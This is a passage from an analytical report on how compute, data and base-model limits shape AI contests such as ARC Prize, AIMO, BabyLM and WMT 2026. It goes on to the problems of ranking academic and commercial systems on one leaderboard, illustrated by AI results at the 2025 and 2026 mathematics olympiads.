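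The hardware was still four L4s, so almost all of this rise must have come from things the cap doesn't cover, such as better open-weight models, more training and better software. NVARC's main model in 2025 had 4 billion parameters. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 2026 entry that scored 87.22% on the public standings with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with more than 100 billion parameters. A model that size normally needs over 200 gigabytes of memory, and the four GPUs have 96 in total. Frieder made it fit by removing some of its parts and storing many of the remaining parameters in three bits each.

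The 2026 contest also introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games with no stated rules or goal. Systems can run for up to nine hours on a single RTX PRO 6000 GPU. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by people new to the game. A system that finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline gets 100%.

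Tufa Labs, a private research laboratory, won with 72.56%. Faisal gives these scores for commercial models:

| Model | With ARC Prize's standard software | With software adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapted software lets a model carry its reasoning over from one move to the next. Tufa Labs' entry scored slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra did on the standard software, but this doesn't mean the entry used a better model, because contestants write software specifically for these games, whereas the standard software is meant to treat all providers alike.

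The software used with a model can greatly raise its score on this test. On the public games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without Zeng and colleagues' software and 95.35% with it. When a game scored below 80, they ran it again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which accounts for part of the gain.

The capped entry was also very cheap to run. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier OpenAI model scored 62.7% in September 2026 at a cost of $26,000. If the contest's GPU rented for $5 an hour, nine hours would cost $45. Neither amount includes development costs.

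### What the cap leaves out

NVIDIA's 2025 win shows how much a team can do before the 12 hours begin. NVIDIA names the two winners as Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, members of its employee group Kaggle Grandmasters of NVIDIA. Grandmaster is Kaggle's highest rank, so the company has a standing team of highly skilled competitors. Before the time limit applied, they generated a large collection of artificial puzzles and trained their model on 3.26 million examples, counting altered copies.

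NVARC also built on the ARChitects' winning system from 2024, which the rules had required them to publish. The ARChitects switched to a new design in 2025 and came second, 7.5 points behind NVARC. Compulsory publication gives every team the same starting point, but a team with more staff and compute can do more with it in the time available.

Small teams benefited from the same rule a year later. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a solver that uses no neural network and costs a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53% on the Kaggle standings. That is about 2.6 points, or little more than one standard deviation, above the average Nguyen and Trinh measured for NVARC's model alone, so adding the solver may not have helped much. Nguyen and Trinh raised the average to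 33.06%, measured over five runs, by training NVARC's model further on 1,920 real puzzles and making better use of the four GPUs.

Artificial puzzles do not always help, however. Nguyen and Trinh built 95,993 of them from 12,000 rules, using CPUs alone. They trained versions of NVARC's model on these puzzles, but none beat the version trained only on real puzzles. NVARC's own artificial puzzles may have suited the test better, or the team's success may have owed more to its engineering. Chollet and colleagues say the entry relied heavily on artificial data, but nobody has published a test that separates the effect of that data from everything else NVIDIA's team did.

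Two 2026 entries show how much scores can differ under the same compute cap. Nguyen and Trinh's best score with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was 56.67%, while Frieder's was 87.22% with the same starting model, hardware and semi-private puzzles. The 30-point gap therefore came from what each team did with the model. In Frieder's system, several agents independently write and test programs, then another agent inspects and revises their answers. Frieder also trained a small helper model to speed up the large one, and used recordings of earlier runs for further training. According to the paper, the result came from many such choices together, "not from any single component".

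Some of that work takes skill and patience, and some takes training compute. Without a record of the hours and GPUs used for each entry, nobody can tell how many of the 30 points a team could have gained by spending money.

Large companies also influence the contest through the models they release. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of colours correctly, although the test prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They take this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. Entrants can't use Gemini, but an open-weight model may have been trained on similar data, in which case everyone who downloads it benefits without knowing by how much.

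### Separating the cap from the model

The AIMO Prize runs olympiad-style mathematics contests with a compute limit, separately from AI companies' own tests of their models on the International Mathematical Olympiad. After NVIDIA's team won the second progress prize in 2025, the organisers arranged for an OpenAI model to attempt the same problems with far more compute. This is closer to a controlled comparison than most because both systems faced the same problems. But OpenAI's model also had different training data and much more training, so its result can't show how much the extra inference compute helped. To measure that, the organisers would have to run the same system with and without the limit.

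There is something close to this for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize tested the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B without the 12-hour limit, and it scored 42.4% at its highest reasoning setting, for $0.45 per puzzle. At its lowest setting it scored 22.8%. Nguyen and Trinh ran the same model under the cap and at first got 26.81%. They then made several changes:

- They trained the model on 1,036 of its own solutions that had turned out to be correct.
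- They cut off its reasoning at a fixed length, so that a few hard puzzles couldn't use up the time.
- They gave every grid one long attempt before giving any grid a second.
- They had the model write a program for each puzzle and checked it on the example grids.

The score rose to 44.03%, slightly above the uncapped result, and they attribute most of the gain to how the system used its time rather than to the extra training. Good engineering can therefore make up for a tight compute limit. The limit may still be a handicap, though, since the same improvements might have raised the uncapped score. The uncapped test also cost only about twice as much per puzzle as the contest.

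The third AIMO contest, in 2026, attracted more than 4,000 teams. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B among the contest's three highest-ranked models. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled this model from its much larger R1. A limit on inference hardware favours distilled models because they need little compute to run, however much was used to train the larger model they learned from.

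### Prize money and the cost of entering

NVARC won $25,000 for first place in 2025. If two engineers each earning $150,000 a year had spent two months on the entry, their salaries alone would have come to $50,000. NVIDIA hasn't said how long the work took, but a company of its size would hardly enter for the money. The publicity is worth more to NVIDIA, which called the winning system a breakthrough in economical reasoning in its announcement.

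Prize money is a poor way for a small team to cover its costs because so few teams win any. Dividing the $50,000 for top scores among all the teams that entered in 2025 gives about $34 each.

The free evaluation runs are worth more to most entrants. Nguyen and Trinh report 189 runs on the hidden puzzles. ARC Prize values a full run at about $50, so these runs used up to $9,450 worth of compute. The organisers therefore subsidise part of the development work too, since teams also learn from each run which ideas are worth keeping.

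The sums were larger in 2026. ARC Prize (2026) offered a total of $2 million, and Faisal reports that it awarded nearly half of that. Chen received about $450,000 for his score and his paper. This would pay for a good deal of compute, but the money comes after the contest, so a team still needs funds or a sponsor to start. Chen's team shares its name with the Fields Model Initiative, which supplies compute to researchers. Faisal doesn't say whether the two are connected or what Chen's system cost to develop, so the result is weak evidence that an individual with ordinary means can win.

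ARC Prize paid some of the money earlier, through milestone prizes for ARC-AGI-3. The first round closed on 30 June and distributed $37,500 among three teams that published their work. ARC Prize (2026) gave first place to Tufa Labs, for a small open-weight model that played by writing and running programs. Tufa Labs also won the final. The early money may have helped it stay ahead, but its rivals had four months to study its code.

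Another part of the budget rewards papers. In 2025 the first paper prize was $50,000, twice the prize for the top score. Judges gave equal weight to accuracy, generality, novelty, completeness, how well the paper explained why its method worked, and how much it helped others towards the 85% target. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won with a network of 7 million parameters that scored about 8%. Third prize went to a method with 76,000 parameters that needs no earlier training and solves a puzzle in about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

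Cheap experiments like these let people without a cluster contribute something useful. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes another, done outside the contest, in which a small model trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by late 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on the public standings, more than NVIDIA's winning score a year earlier. It was still more than 50 points behind the leaders, so a team relying on such ideas would do better in the paper competition than in the ranking.

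### Supplying compute instead of limiting it

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which Štefánik and colleagues organised for NeurIPS 2026, takes the opposite approach. Teams may apply for up to 10,000 hours on NVIDIA H200 GPUs from the Fields Model Initiative, enough to run more than four of them continuously for three months. A typical academic can use about four GPUs at a time, often older ones, so the full grant would at least double what most university entrants have.

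The contest is about whether a language model that has solved a mathematics problem really understood how to do it. The organisers alter the problem, for example by changing its numbers, and check whether the model still solves it. Entrants must predict the outcome from the model's internal activity and other signals. Guessing would be right half the time, and the better of two simple methods the organisers tested reached about 69%.

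Štefánik and colleagues combine the grants with a cap on compute at evaluation. Submissions run offline on a machine with eight GPUs and get an hour per problem. A separate track for methods that need a lot of training uses models below 10 billion parameters. The organisers also provide working example systems, which save every team some engineering time and most help the teams with the fewest engineers.

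The grants are far more valuable than the prizes. If an H200 rented for $3 an hour, 10,000 hours would cost $30,000, while the organisers hoped a sponsor would pay each track's winner $500. Unlike prize money, the compute reaches teams in time for them to use it in the competition, whether or not they win.

Offering the grant widely also takes a lot of compute. The organisers expected 20 to 40 good submissions, and twenty full grants would take 200,000 GPU-hours, about half of what AlgoPerf's organisers used for scoring. Teams must justify their request in a proposal, so some will probably get less than they ask for, and groups with experience of writing proposals may do better. A company with 100,000 GPU-hours of its own could also apply, and with a full grant it would have eleven times as much compute as a team that had only the grant.

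Whether such grants change who wins is an open question. The organisers could help answer it by publishing each team's grant beside its rank. If they received more good proposals than they could fund, they could also choose among them at random. This would be the first randomised experiment on how compute affects contest results, and it would add no cost.

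## Contests that fix the training data or the base model: BabyLM and two WMT 2026 tasks

ARC Prize and the AIMO Prize limit compute at evaluation but put almost no limits on training. BabyLM, a yearly shared task that began in 2023, instead limits how much text a model may learn from. Two tasks at WMT in 2026 required teams to start from the same trained model. BabyLM's organisers found that submissions that used more compute tended to score higher under a fixed data limit, and they then changed the rules.

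### A child's share of text

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while modern language models usually train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for a contest with human-sized data: to build better models of how people learn language, to provide a cheap way to try out training methods, and to extend research on training "beyond highly funded industry groups".

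BabyLM's Strict track allows 100 million words of training text, and its Strict-Small track allows 10 million. In 2023, all teams in these tracks had to use the organisers' text, more than half of which was transcribed or scripted speech. Teams can now choose their own text within these limits.

BLiMP, the contest's best-known test, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Other tests, drawn from GLUE and SuperGLUE, cover tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and models get extra training for each task. Later editions added tests of world knowledge and of how closely a model resembles people, for example whether people read words more slowly when the model predicts them badly. The organisers keep some tests hidden until shortly before the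 deadline.

The first BabyLM contest attracted 31 teams, which submitted 162 models. All the participants came from universities or independent research institutions, and 29 of the teams entered Strict-Small, the track that needs the least compute. The contest therefore opened this kind of research to small groups. But because no company teams took part, the results can't show whether an industry group would have won under the same data limit.

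### Unlimited passes in 2023 and 2024

BabyLM's rules at first let teams train on the same text as often as they liked. ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both the Strict and Strict-Small tracks in 2023. The Strict version trained on its 100 million words more than 450 times, for a total of at least 45 billion words. The Strict-Small version trained on its 10 million words more than 2,000 times, for a total of at least 20 billion.

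In the Strict track it scored 0.74 overall, ahead of Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens and scored 0.71 in the organisers' evaluation. The lead came almost entirely from one test, which checks whether a model relies on grammatical rules rather than superficial patterns. Llama 2 did better on the GLUE tasks, 0.84 to 0.78, even though it was only given examples in its prompt and had no extra training for the tasks.

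Besides making many passes over the data, ELC-BERT used an improved network design, and Warstadt and colleagues credit much of its success to that design. But they point out that many of the best entries used a lot of compute, and that training for hundreds of passes doesn't make research easier on a university budget. Children don't learn that way either. Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude that models can learn robust grammatical patterns from this much text, but not yet by a process that resembles human learning.

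*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes the next edition, which provided improved text but kept the 100-million-word limit. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports, as one conclusion from that year, that models with more compute tended to score higher.

Charpentier and Samuel won both text tracks again that year with GPT-BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. Their repeated success suggests that the link between compute and score may partly reflect skill, since good teams may also train for longer.

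Capping one resource tends to shift the competition to resources the rules don't limit. If the rules cap the amount of text, a team can still improve its model by training longer on the text it has, which favours teams with more GPUs. If the organisers then limit the number of passes over the text, a team can use its compute for a larger model, more tuning trials or finding better text.

### A limit of ten passes in 2025

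In 2025 the BabyLM organisers limited the total number of words a ranked model could be trained on, counting repeats, to 100 million in Strict-Small and 1 billion in the other tracks. That allows about ten passes over a full-sized collection. The limit would have cut ELC-BERT's training at least 200-fold in Strict-Small and 45-fold in Strict. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that unlimited passes had given groups with more compute a significant advantage, and that children don't hear everything hundreds of times.

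After this change, the link between training compute and score was much weaker than in 2024. They found no strong link in either text track, only in a new track, where models could learn from the feedback of a larger "teacher" model.

An effective cap should produce this result, but the result is weak evidence that the cap worked. The two text tracks had only 22 models in total, too few to reveal a moderate link. A cap also makes entries more alike in compute, so any remaining effect is harder to see. The scoring had also changed, with tests of human-likeness now included in the average.

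The cap did not make the previous champion, GPT-BERT, easier to beat. The organisers retrained it within the new limit as a baseline, and its best version scored 63.0 on the language tasks. The winner of the Strict track, a diffusion model that fills in hidden words over several steps, scored 58.4. In Strict-Small, the winner beat the best baseline 58.3 to 57.3 by hiding the words it was currently predicting worst. Charpentier had by then become an organiser and helped train the baselines, so entrants were competing against a version of GPT-BERT trained with its designer's expertise.

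Entrants also had to report how much compute they used for both development and final training. Teams rarely disclose this, as the earlier sections showed. But Charpentier and colleagues compare scores only with final training compute, so their analysis doesn't show whether teams that ran more experiments did better.

The organisers also made testing less demanding. Models must be trained separately for each GLUE task, which had been a burden for small teams. The organisers cut the largest of these tasks to 10,000 training examples, after checking that existing models still ranked in the same order, and dropped tasks whose scores correlated closely with those of others.

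### The 2026 edition

The limits on text and passes remained in 2026. Gul and colleagues concede that well-funded groups still have an advantage because they can afford more prototypes and tuning trials. They argue that poorer groups can at least reproduce the resulting recipes in later years.

The BabyLM organizers considered limiting compute directly but decided against it, because counting every calculation is harder than counting words and might have put some teams off. They also doubt that entries use more computation than a child's brain does. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) studies recursive models, one approach that remains open without a compute limit. A recursive model runs text through the same layers several times, so it can use more compute in a single pass without reading more words.

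The rules on teacher models also give well-resourced teams a possible advantage. Text generated by a teacher counts towards the word limit, and a model may not be trained on the teacher's internal state or its probabilities for each word. But the teacher can be a model trained on trillions of words, and teams may train it further without restriction. A team with a large cluster could therefore develop a teacher that generates unusually useful text, with only that text counting towards the limit.

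A new track in 2026 gave teams 100 million words to divide among English, Dutch and Chinese. Teams have to find the best mixture by experiment, so the track also rewards running more tuning trials. The organisers dropped the separate tracks for images and teacher feedback because they had attracted too few entries.

Unusual designs can also take extra engineering. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes models that learn how to split words into parts, which needed custom software to connect them to the official tests.

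The organisers don't appear to have published the 2026 winners or a new analysis of compute. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports the results of a separate contest for Chinese, in which 18 teams reached the final stage and three different teams won the three tracks. That contest's organisers reproduced the winning result in one track before confirming it, which took little compute because the models are so small.

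### One small model for everyone

WMT's 2026 task on language models with limited resources fixes the starting model instead of the amount of text. The call for participation (WMT, 2026) requires every team to train one model based on Qwen3.5-2B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about 2 billion parameters. The model has to translate, answer multiple-choice questions, correct spelling and grammar, and solve mathematics problems. The languages are Ukrainian and two small minority languages of eastern Germany, Upper Sorbian and Lower Sorbian.

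A model of this size can be trained on a single good GPU, so the rule removes the advantage of owning a better or larger model. But the call mentions no limit on training compute or the number of tuning trials. Training text may matter even more, because very little exists in Sorbian. A team that can pay speakers to write or check examples could gain more than it would in a contest on English.

### Compressing the same 12-billion-parameter model

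WMT's model compression task asks teams to make a translation model smaller and faster without making its translations worse. In the constrained track, WMT (2026) requires teams to compress Gemma 3 12B and limits the data they may use to adjust it. In the unconstrained track, teams can choose another model with fewer than 20 billion parameters and use any data. Teams in both tracks submit code, which the organisers run on one NVIDIA H100 GPU.

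*Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 participating teams, including Microsoft, the Latvian language technology company Tilde, and university groups from India, Japan, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The four organisers work at Microsoft and at FBK, an Italian research institute, and both institutions also had entries.

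These are some of the results. Speed is in characters per second, and an automatic metric scores quality out of 100.

| System | Base model | Size (GiB) | Speed | Czech–German | English–Chinese | English–Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | Gemma 3 | 22.7 | 735 | 56.3 | 77.0 | 61.5 |
| Microsoft, 8-bit | Gemma 3 | 10.7 | 5,591 | 56.2 | 76.7 | 61.0 |
| CometCut, 4-bit | Gemma 3 | 7.9 | 2,885 | 56.3 | 76.6 | 60.6 |
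| Pare4Bit, constrained | Gemma 3 | 7.1 | 1,671 | 56.8 | 76.4 | 60.1 |
| Pare4Bit, unconstrained | Gemma 4 | 9.6 | 1,070 | 58.7 | 79.1 | 68.2 |

With the base model fixed, the best entries were practically tied on quality. They all relied on quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits and needs little or no training, so a small team can do it about as well as Microsoft. More ambitious methods mostly failed. Two universities replaced the model's large tables of numbers with simpler approximations, and their entries scored between 24 and 32 on Czech-to-German translation.

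The competition therefore moved to speed, where Microsoft had written its own software for running the model. Its 8-bit entry was the fastest of those that kept their quality in all three language pairs. It translated 12,670 characters per second when given 256 Czech texts at a time. FBK's best entry reached 9,160 with vLLM, a free program, so a team without Microsoft's engineers could get more than 70% of the speed. Poor software was a much greater handicap. One of the organisers' baselines took 12,234 seconds on a test that the fastest system finished in 83, and Gowda and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the software.

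The two Pare4Bit entries show how much the base model matters. The team used 4-bit compression in both tracks but switched to the newer Gemma 4 in the unconstrained track. Quality rose by 1.9 to 8.1 points, depending on the language pair. Google had already trained this version of Gemma 4 to work well at 4 bits, so the team gained mostly by choosing a better model to download.

Other unconstrained teams did far more training. Tilde started from its own 15-billion-parameter model, which it had distilled from a 30-billion-parameter model. The size limit applied only to the smaller model. In Czech to German, Tilde beat Pare4Bit by 0.6 points on one metric and lost to it on another, so a freely downloadable model worked about as well there as a company's own.

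*ESTS at WMT26* (Martin, Bandarkar and Peng, 2026) describes how a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed about three-quarters of the parameters of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and retrained the rest on six GPUs, using about 44,000 translations written by GPT-5.1. The team's Chinese system took up only 5.15 GiB but scored 72.4, well below Pare4Bit's 79.1.

The quality scores may be unreliable because the organisers didn't yet have reference translations or human ratings. A system from the research centre Vicomtech, with a quarter of some of its layers removed, scored nine points higher than the uncompressed model in Arabic on one metric and slightly lower on another. Microsoft raised its 4-bit system's Arabic score from 62.1 to 64.3 by generating four translations and using a quality-estimation model to choose one, which more than halved the system's speed. Human judges might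 not see the same improvement.

### Whether small-scale results hold for large models

Contests with small models are affordable, but a method that wins there may not help a large model. BabyLM's 2025 baselines offer a limited test of this, because the organisers trained the same designs on 10 million and 100 million words. They list seven results for each amount, six from versions of GPT-BERT and one from the older GPT-2. On the language tasks, the seven ranked in the same order with both amounts, except for a tie for first with 10 million words. On human-likeness, GPT-2 came first with 10 million words and last with 100 million.

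A tenfold increase is also small compared with the gap between the Strict track and commercial models. Llama 2 trained on more than 10,000 times as much text as the track allows, and newer models have trained on even more.

Some abilities don't appear at BabyLM's scale. Charpentier and colleagues tried to replace the extra training for GLUE with instructions in the prompt, but the models could not reliably learn from a prompt. They cite research in which the internal mechanism for this developed only after a model had been trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Their Strict baseline was trained on about 1.6 billion tokens over ten passes. Scores on the world-knowledge test were close to chance in 2025, so the contest provides little evidence about which methods help a model learn facts.

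Researchers disagree about whether new optimizers keep their advantage in larger models, which is another reason for caution. A method can also appear to fail in larger models because nobody has tuned it for them.

Ideas have moved successfully in the other direction. The design behind ELC-BERT combined several improvements that researchers had developed for larger models, including the way Microsoft's DeBERTa handles word positions. Small groups can therefore benefit from industry research without repeating it.

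Warstadt and colleagues hope that small experiments will also improve large models. They mention the share of words that BERT hides during training, which researchers left poorly tuned for years even though hundreds of papers used the procedure. Entrants in a cheap contest might find such mistakes sooner. Testing that hope directly would require training a winning BabyLM method and a standard one on much more text. The findings papers for 2023 and 2025 report no such experiment, and few of the university groups that enter BabyLM could afford one.

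## Whether academic and commercial systems belong on one leaderboard

BabyLM and the two WMT tasks make entries comparable by limiting the text or the model a team may start from, which keeps out most of the strongest systems. Many leaderboards instead rank everything together, from a doctoral student's small model to a commercial product that cost millions of dollars to train. Results from the 2025 and 2026 mathematics olympiads show what readers can and cannot learn from such a list.

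### The case for one ranking

Someone choosing a translation service wants the best one and usually doesn't care who built it. With separate rankings, that person has to guess how the winners compare. For example, a reader who saw only WMT's constrained ranking in 2025 would not have known that judges preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to that ranking's winner.

Researchers also need to know what is achievable, so that they don't spend a year on a problem that someone has already solved. A system that solves a task shows that the task can be solved, even if nobody outside the company knows how the system works. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of evidence an existence proof and accepts that it can come from a closed model, which people can use only through its owner's service.

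A common ranking can also show how far behind a method is. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on the same benchmarks, and the gap looks different on private benchmarks than on public ones. The post suggests that developers of open models have trained on some public test material or tuned their models to it. This would be hard to detect if open and closed models were tested on different benchmarks.

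However, a leaderboard measures the gap properly only if every system is tested under the same conditions. The discussion of *How far behind are open models* includes ARC-AGI-2 scores from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. CAISI measured 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 63% for Claude Opus 4.6, a gap of 17 points. The official score for Opus 4.6 was about 69%, so a leaderboard that combined it with CAISI's score for DeepSeek would show a gap of about 23 points.

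One overall score can also hide where the gap lies. For this reason, *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) criticizes the attention people pay to a popular index that combines about ten tests. Two models with the same average may differ greatly in programming or mathematics.

### What a score can show about an idea

One objection to ranking academic and commercial systems together is that a score mixes the effects of method, data and compute. Anna Rogers made it in a 2019 essay, *How the Transformers Broke NLP Leaderboards*, and Tal Linzen made a related argument in a 2020 paper, *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* The argument is that researchers treat a high rank as evidence for the entrant's method, but extra data or compute can raise a score without improving the method, so a ranking of systems with unequal resources can't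 show which method is better.

The second premise is well supported, since a larger tuning budget alone can change which method wins. The first is easier to dispute. Defenders of a single leaderboard can reply that it ranks finished systems, and that anyone who wants to compare ideas should run a controlled experiment. This is a good answer for someone choosing a product but less satisfactory for researchers, because reviewers and funders do use rankings to judge research.

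A second reply is that the ability to use a lot of data is itself a merit. A method that keeps improving with more text is more useful than one that stops, and a contest with a small data limit may never reveal the difference. But Linzen's concern was that leaderboards reward only this merit. If entrants may train on any amount of text, a design gets no credit for learning quickly from a little. A common leaderboard therefore can't replace a contest with a data limit, like BabyLM, because the two measure different things.

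Commercial products make it even harder to trace a score to its cause. As Michaelov and colleagues explain, a product may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools. A company could raise its arithmetic score by adding a calculator, and outsiders might think the model itself had improved. Researchers can at least run an open-weight model on its own, without the software around it.

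### Closed systems that change

In *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, Rogers (2023) argues that closed models cannot be studied meaningfully in scientific papers. Outsiders don't know what a closed model was trained on, so they can't rule out that its training data included the test data. Its owner can also change or withdraw it, and then nobody can repeat the experiment. She therefore proposes that a model should be a "requisite baseline", which every paper has to compare itself with, only if it is open and reasonably reproducible.

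To show how much a product can change, Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither version of GPT-3.5 is available any more. The problem remains, as Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that guarantees both that users can choose an exact version and that it will stay available for long enough.

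Some of these problems have partial remedies. Organisers can write new questions after a model's release, so the model can't have trained on them. They can also publish the date and version of each test so that readers know what the score refers to, although readers can't reproduce it once the model is no longer available.

Open-weight models have problems too. Their developers may keep the training data secret, and the gap between the models' scores on public and private benchmarks suggests that some were trained on test material. Results can also vary with the hardware and software used to run the model.

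Under Rogers's rule, researchers should not have to compare their systems with closed models. A leaderboard can still include closed models, and readers can benefit from seeing them there. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main NLP conferences, similarly tells reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines.

### The 2025 mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems worth seven points apiece. About 8% of contestants receive a gold medal, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved the first five problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold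 for gold.

On a leaderboard the two companies would be tied. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* collects their statements, which describe different tests:

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | "More thinking time" than usual |
| Help | No tools or internet | General hints and a collection of good solutions to earlier problems |
| Attempts | Few details of the set-up | Explored several solutions in parallel before answering |
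| Compute | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Grading | Three former medallists, who had to agree | IMO graders |

OpenAI declined an invitation to a version of the contest that used Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The company says nobody offered it a version in ordinary language.

The grading of DeepMind's entry was more independent, but the organisers could still check only the finished proofs. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the 35 points. He also said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods or how much compute they used, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

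In the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), one of the contest's graders objects to the word "officially" in such announcements. The grader argues that consulting a few individual graders is very different from having the contest's own officials approve the marking, and calls for an arbiter outside the AI companies to set and publish the test conditions.

Before the contest, Joseph Myers pointed out in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that a fair comparison with students requires the same marking schemes, which the IMO does not publish. He thought AI developers should therefore have asked the organisers well in advance to mark their proofs after the students'.

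### Tao's argument

The mathematician Terence Tao, himself an IMO gold medallist, argued that such results are hard to compare because success depends heavily on the conditions. He asked readers to imagine that the adult who leads a national team could change the rules for the six students. The leader might:

- give them several days for each problem, or put them in a machine that makes months pass for them during the exam
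- rewrite the problems in a more convenient form
- let them use computers, textbooks or the internet
- let them work on one problem together
- steer them towards promising approaches
- collect six solutions to each problem and submit only the best
- withdraw the team silently if none of the solutions is good enough.

The students would still have written every solution, but a team that might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold with some of these changes. Most of the changes have a counterpart in AI. The time machine corresponds to running a model on far more hardware, and choosing among six solutions is best-of-N selection, if the team leader can tell which solution is best.

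To see how much this selection could matter, suppose each student has a 50% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, and each attempt earns either seven points or none. One student will average 21 points. If the leader can always recognise a correct solution, the team fails on a problem only when all six students do, which has a chance of (1/2)⁶, or 1/64. The average therefore rises to about 41 points. Real students, like repeated attempts by one model, tend to fail on the same problems, so the true gain would be smaller.

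Tao's last change, silent withdrawal, affects which results the public hears about. If ten companies try the problems privately and only the two with good scores announce them, readers will overestimate how well such systems usually do. Tao concluded that nobody should make simple comparisons between AI systems, or between AI and students, unless someone other than the competing teams controls the test. He also declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed before the contest.

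*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts these objections but argues that they matter mainly for comparing AI systems with each other. Almost all school students would still score zero with most of the extra help Tao describes, so a gold-level score was remarkable whatever the exact conditions. This fits the distinction Michaelov and colleagues draw. The two results showed that language models could solve five olympiad problems, but not that the two companies' models were equally good.

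The problems made the comparison even less informative. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) cites difficulty ratings by the US team's coach, who rated the five problems that the models solved from 5 to 25 and the sixth 50, a level that only two other IMO problems since 2000 had reached. A model slightly better than its rival would probably have got the same score, because no problem was rated between 25 and 50.

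### Other results on the 2025 problems

MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics contests, tried the 2025 problems on models that were already available to the public. For each of four attempts at a problem, a model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament, for a total of 128 solutions per problem. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved the third problem and earned substantial partial credit on two others, counting only the best of its four attempts at each.

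A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, then reached the full gold-medal score with the same model, using only prompts and software around it and no extra training. So a small academic group could match the companies' special systems by renting a commercial model. The professor had not registered his method before the contest, so his result doesn't meet Tao's condition, though OpenAI's doesn't either. A single leaderboard entry for "Gemini 2.5 Pro" would have been misleading, because the model's score depended so much on the software around it.

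Later scores on the same problems are harder to interpret because the solutions are now public. LLM Stats' *IMO 2025* leaderboard lists only one model, MiniMax's M3, and gives it 35 points. Two AI judges graded its proofs, and the lower mark counted. M3 has the same score as the 2025 systems, but it may have learned from solutions published after those systems were tested.

### The 2026 olympiad

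A year later, at the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, several systems reached the maximum score of 42. One was a model from the social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu in Chinese), according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The model was the lightest of three in its family, and RedNote planned to release it openly. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports that a system from the Chinese technology company Huawei also got full marks. Seven of the 666 students got full marks.

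The conditions were closer to what Tao had asked for. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit solutions by a deadline. RedNote said that the rules prohibited human help during the test and that the organisers graded the solutions. Companies therefore no longer controlled the timing or grading. But a company with more machines could still make more attempts before the deadline.

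Unofficial tests on the 2026 IMO problems produced conflicting results. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four systems and reported 42 points for each, including OpenAI's model and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-agent company Cline, describes a test in which Kimi K3 scored 35, seven points behind OpenAI's model, which is the value of one problem. A leaderboard that copied scores from both tests could show Kimi K3 either tied with OpenAI's model or behind it.

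### Score against cost

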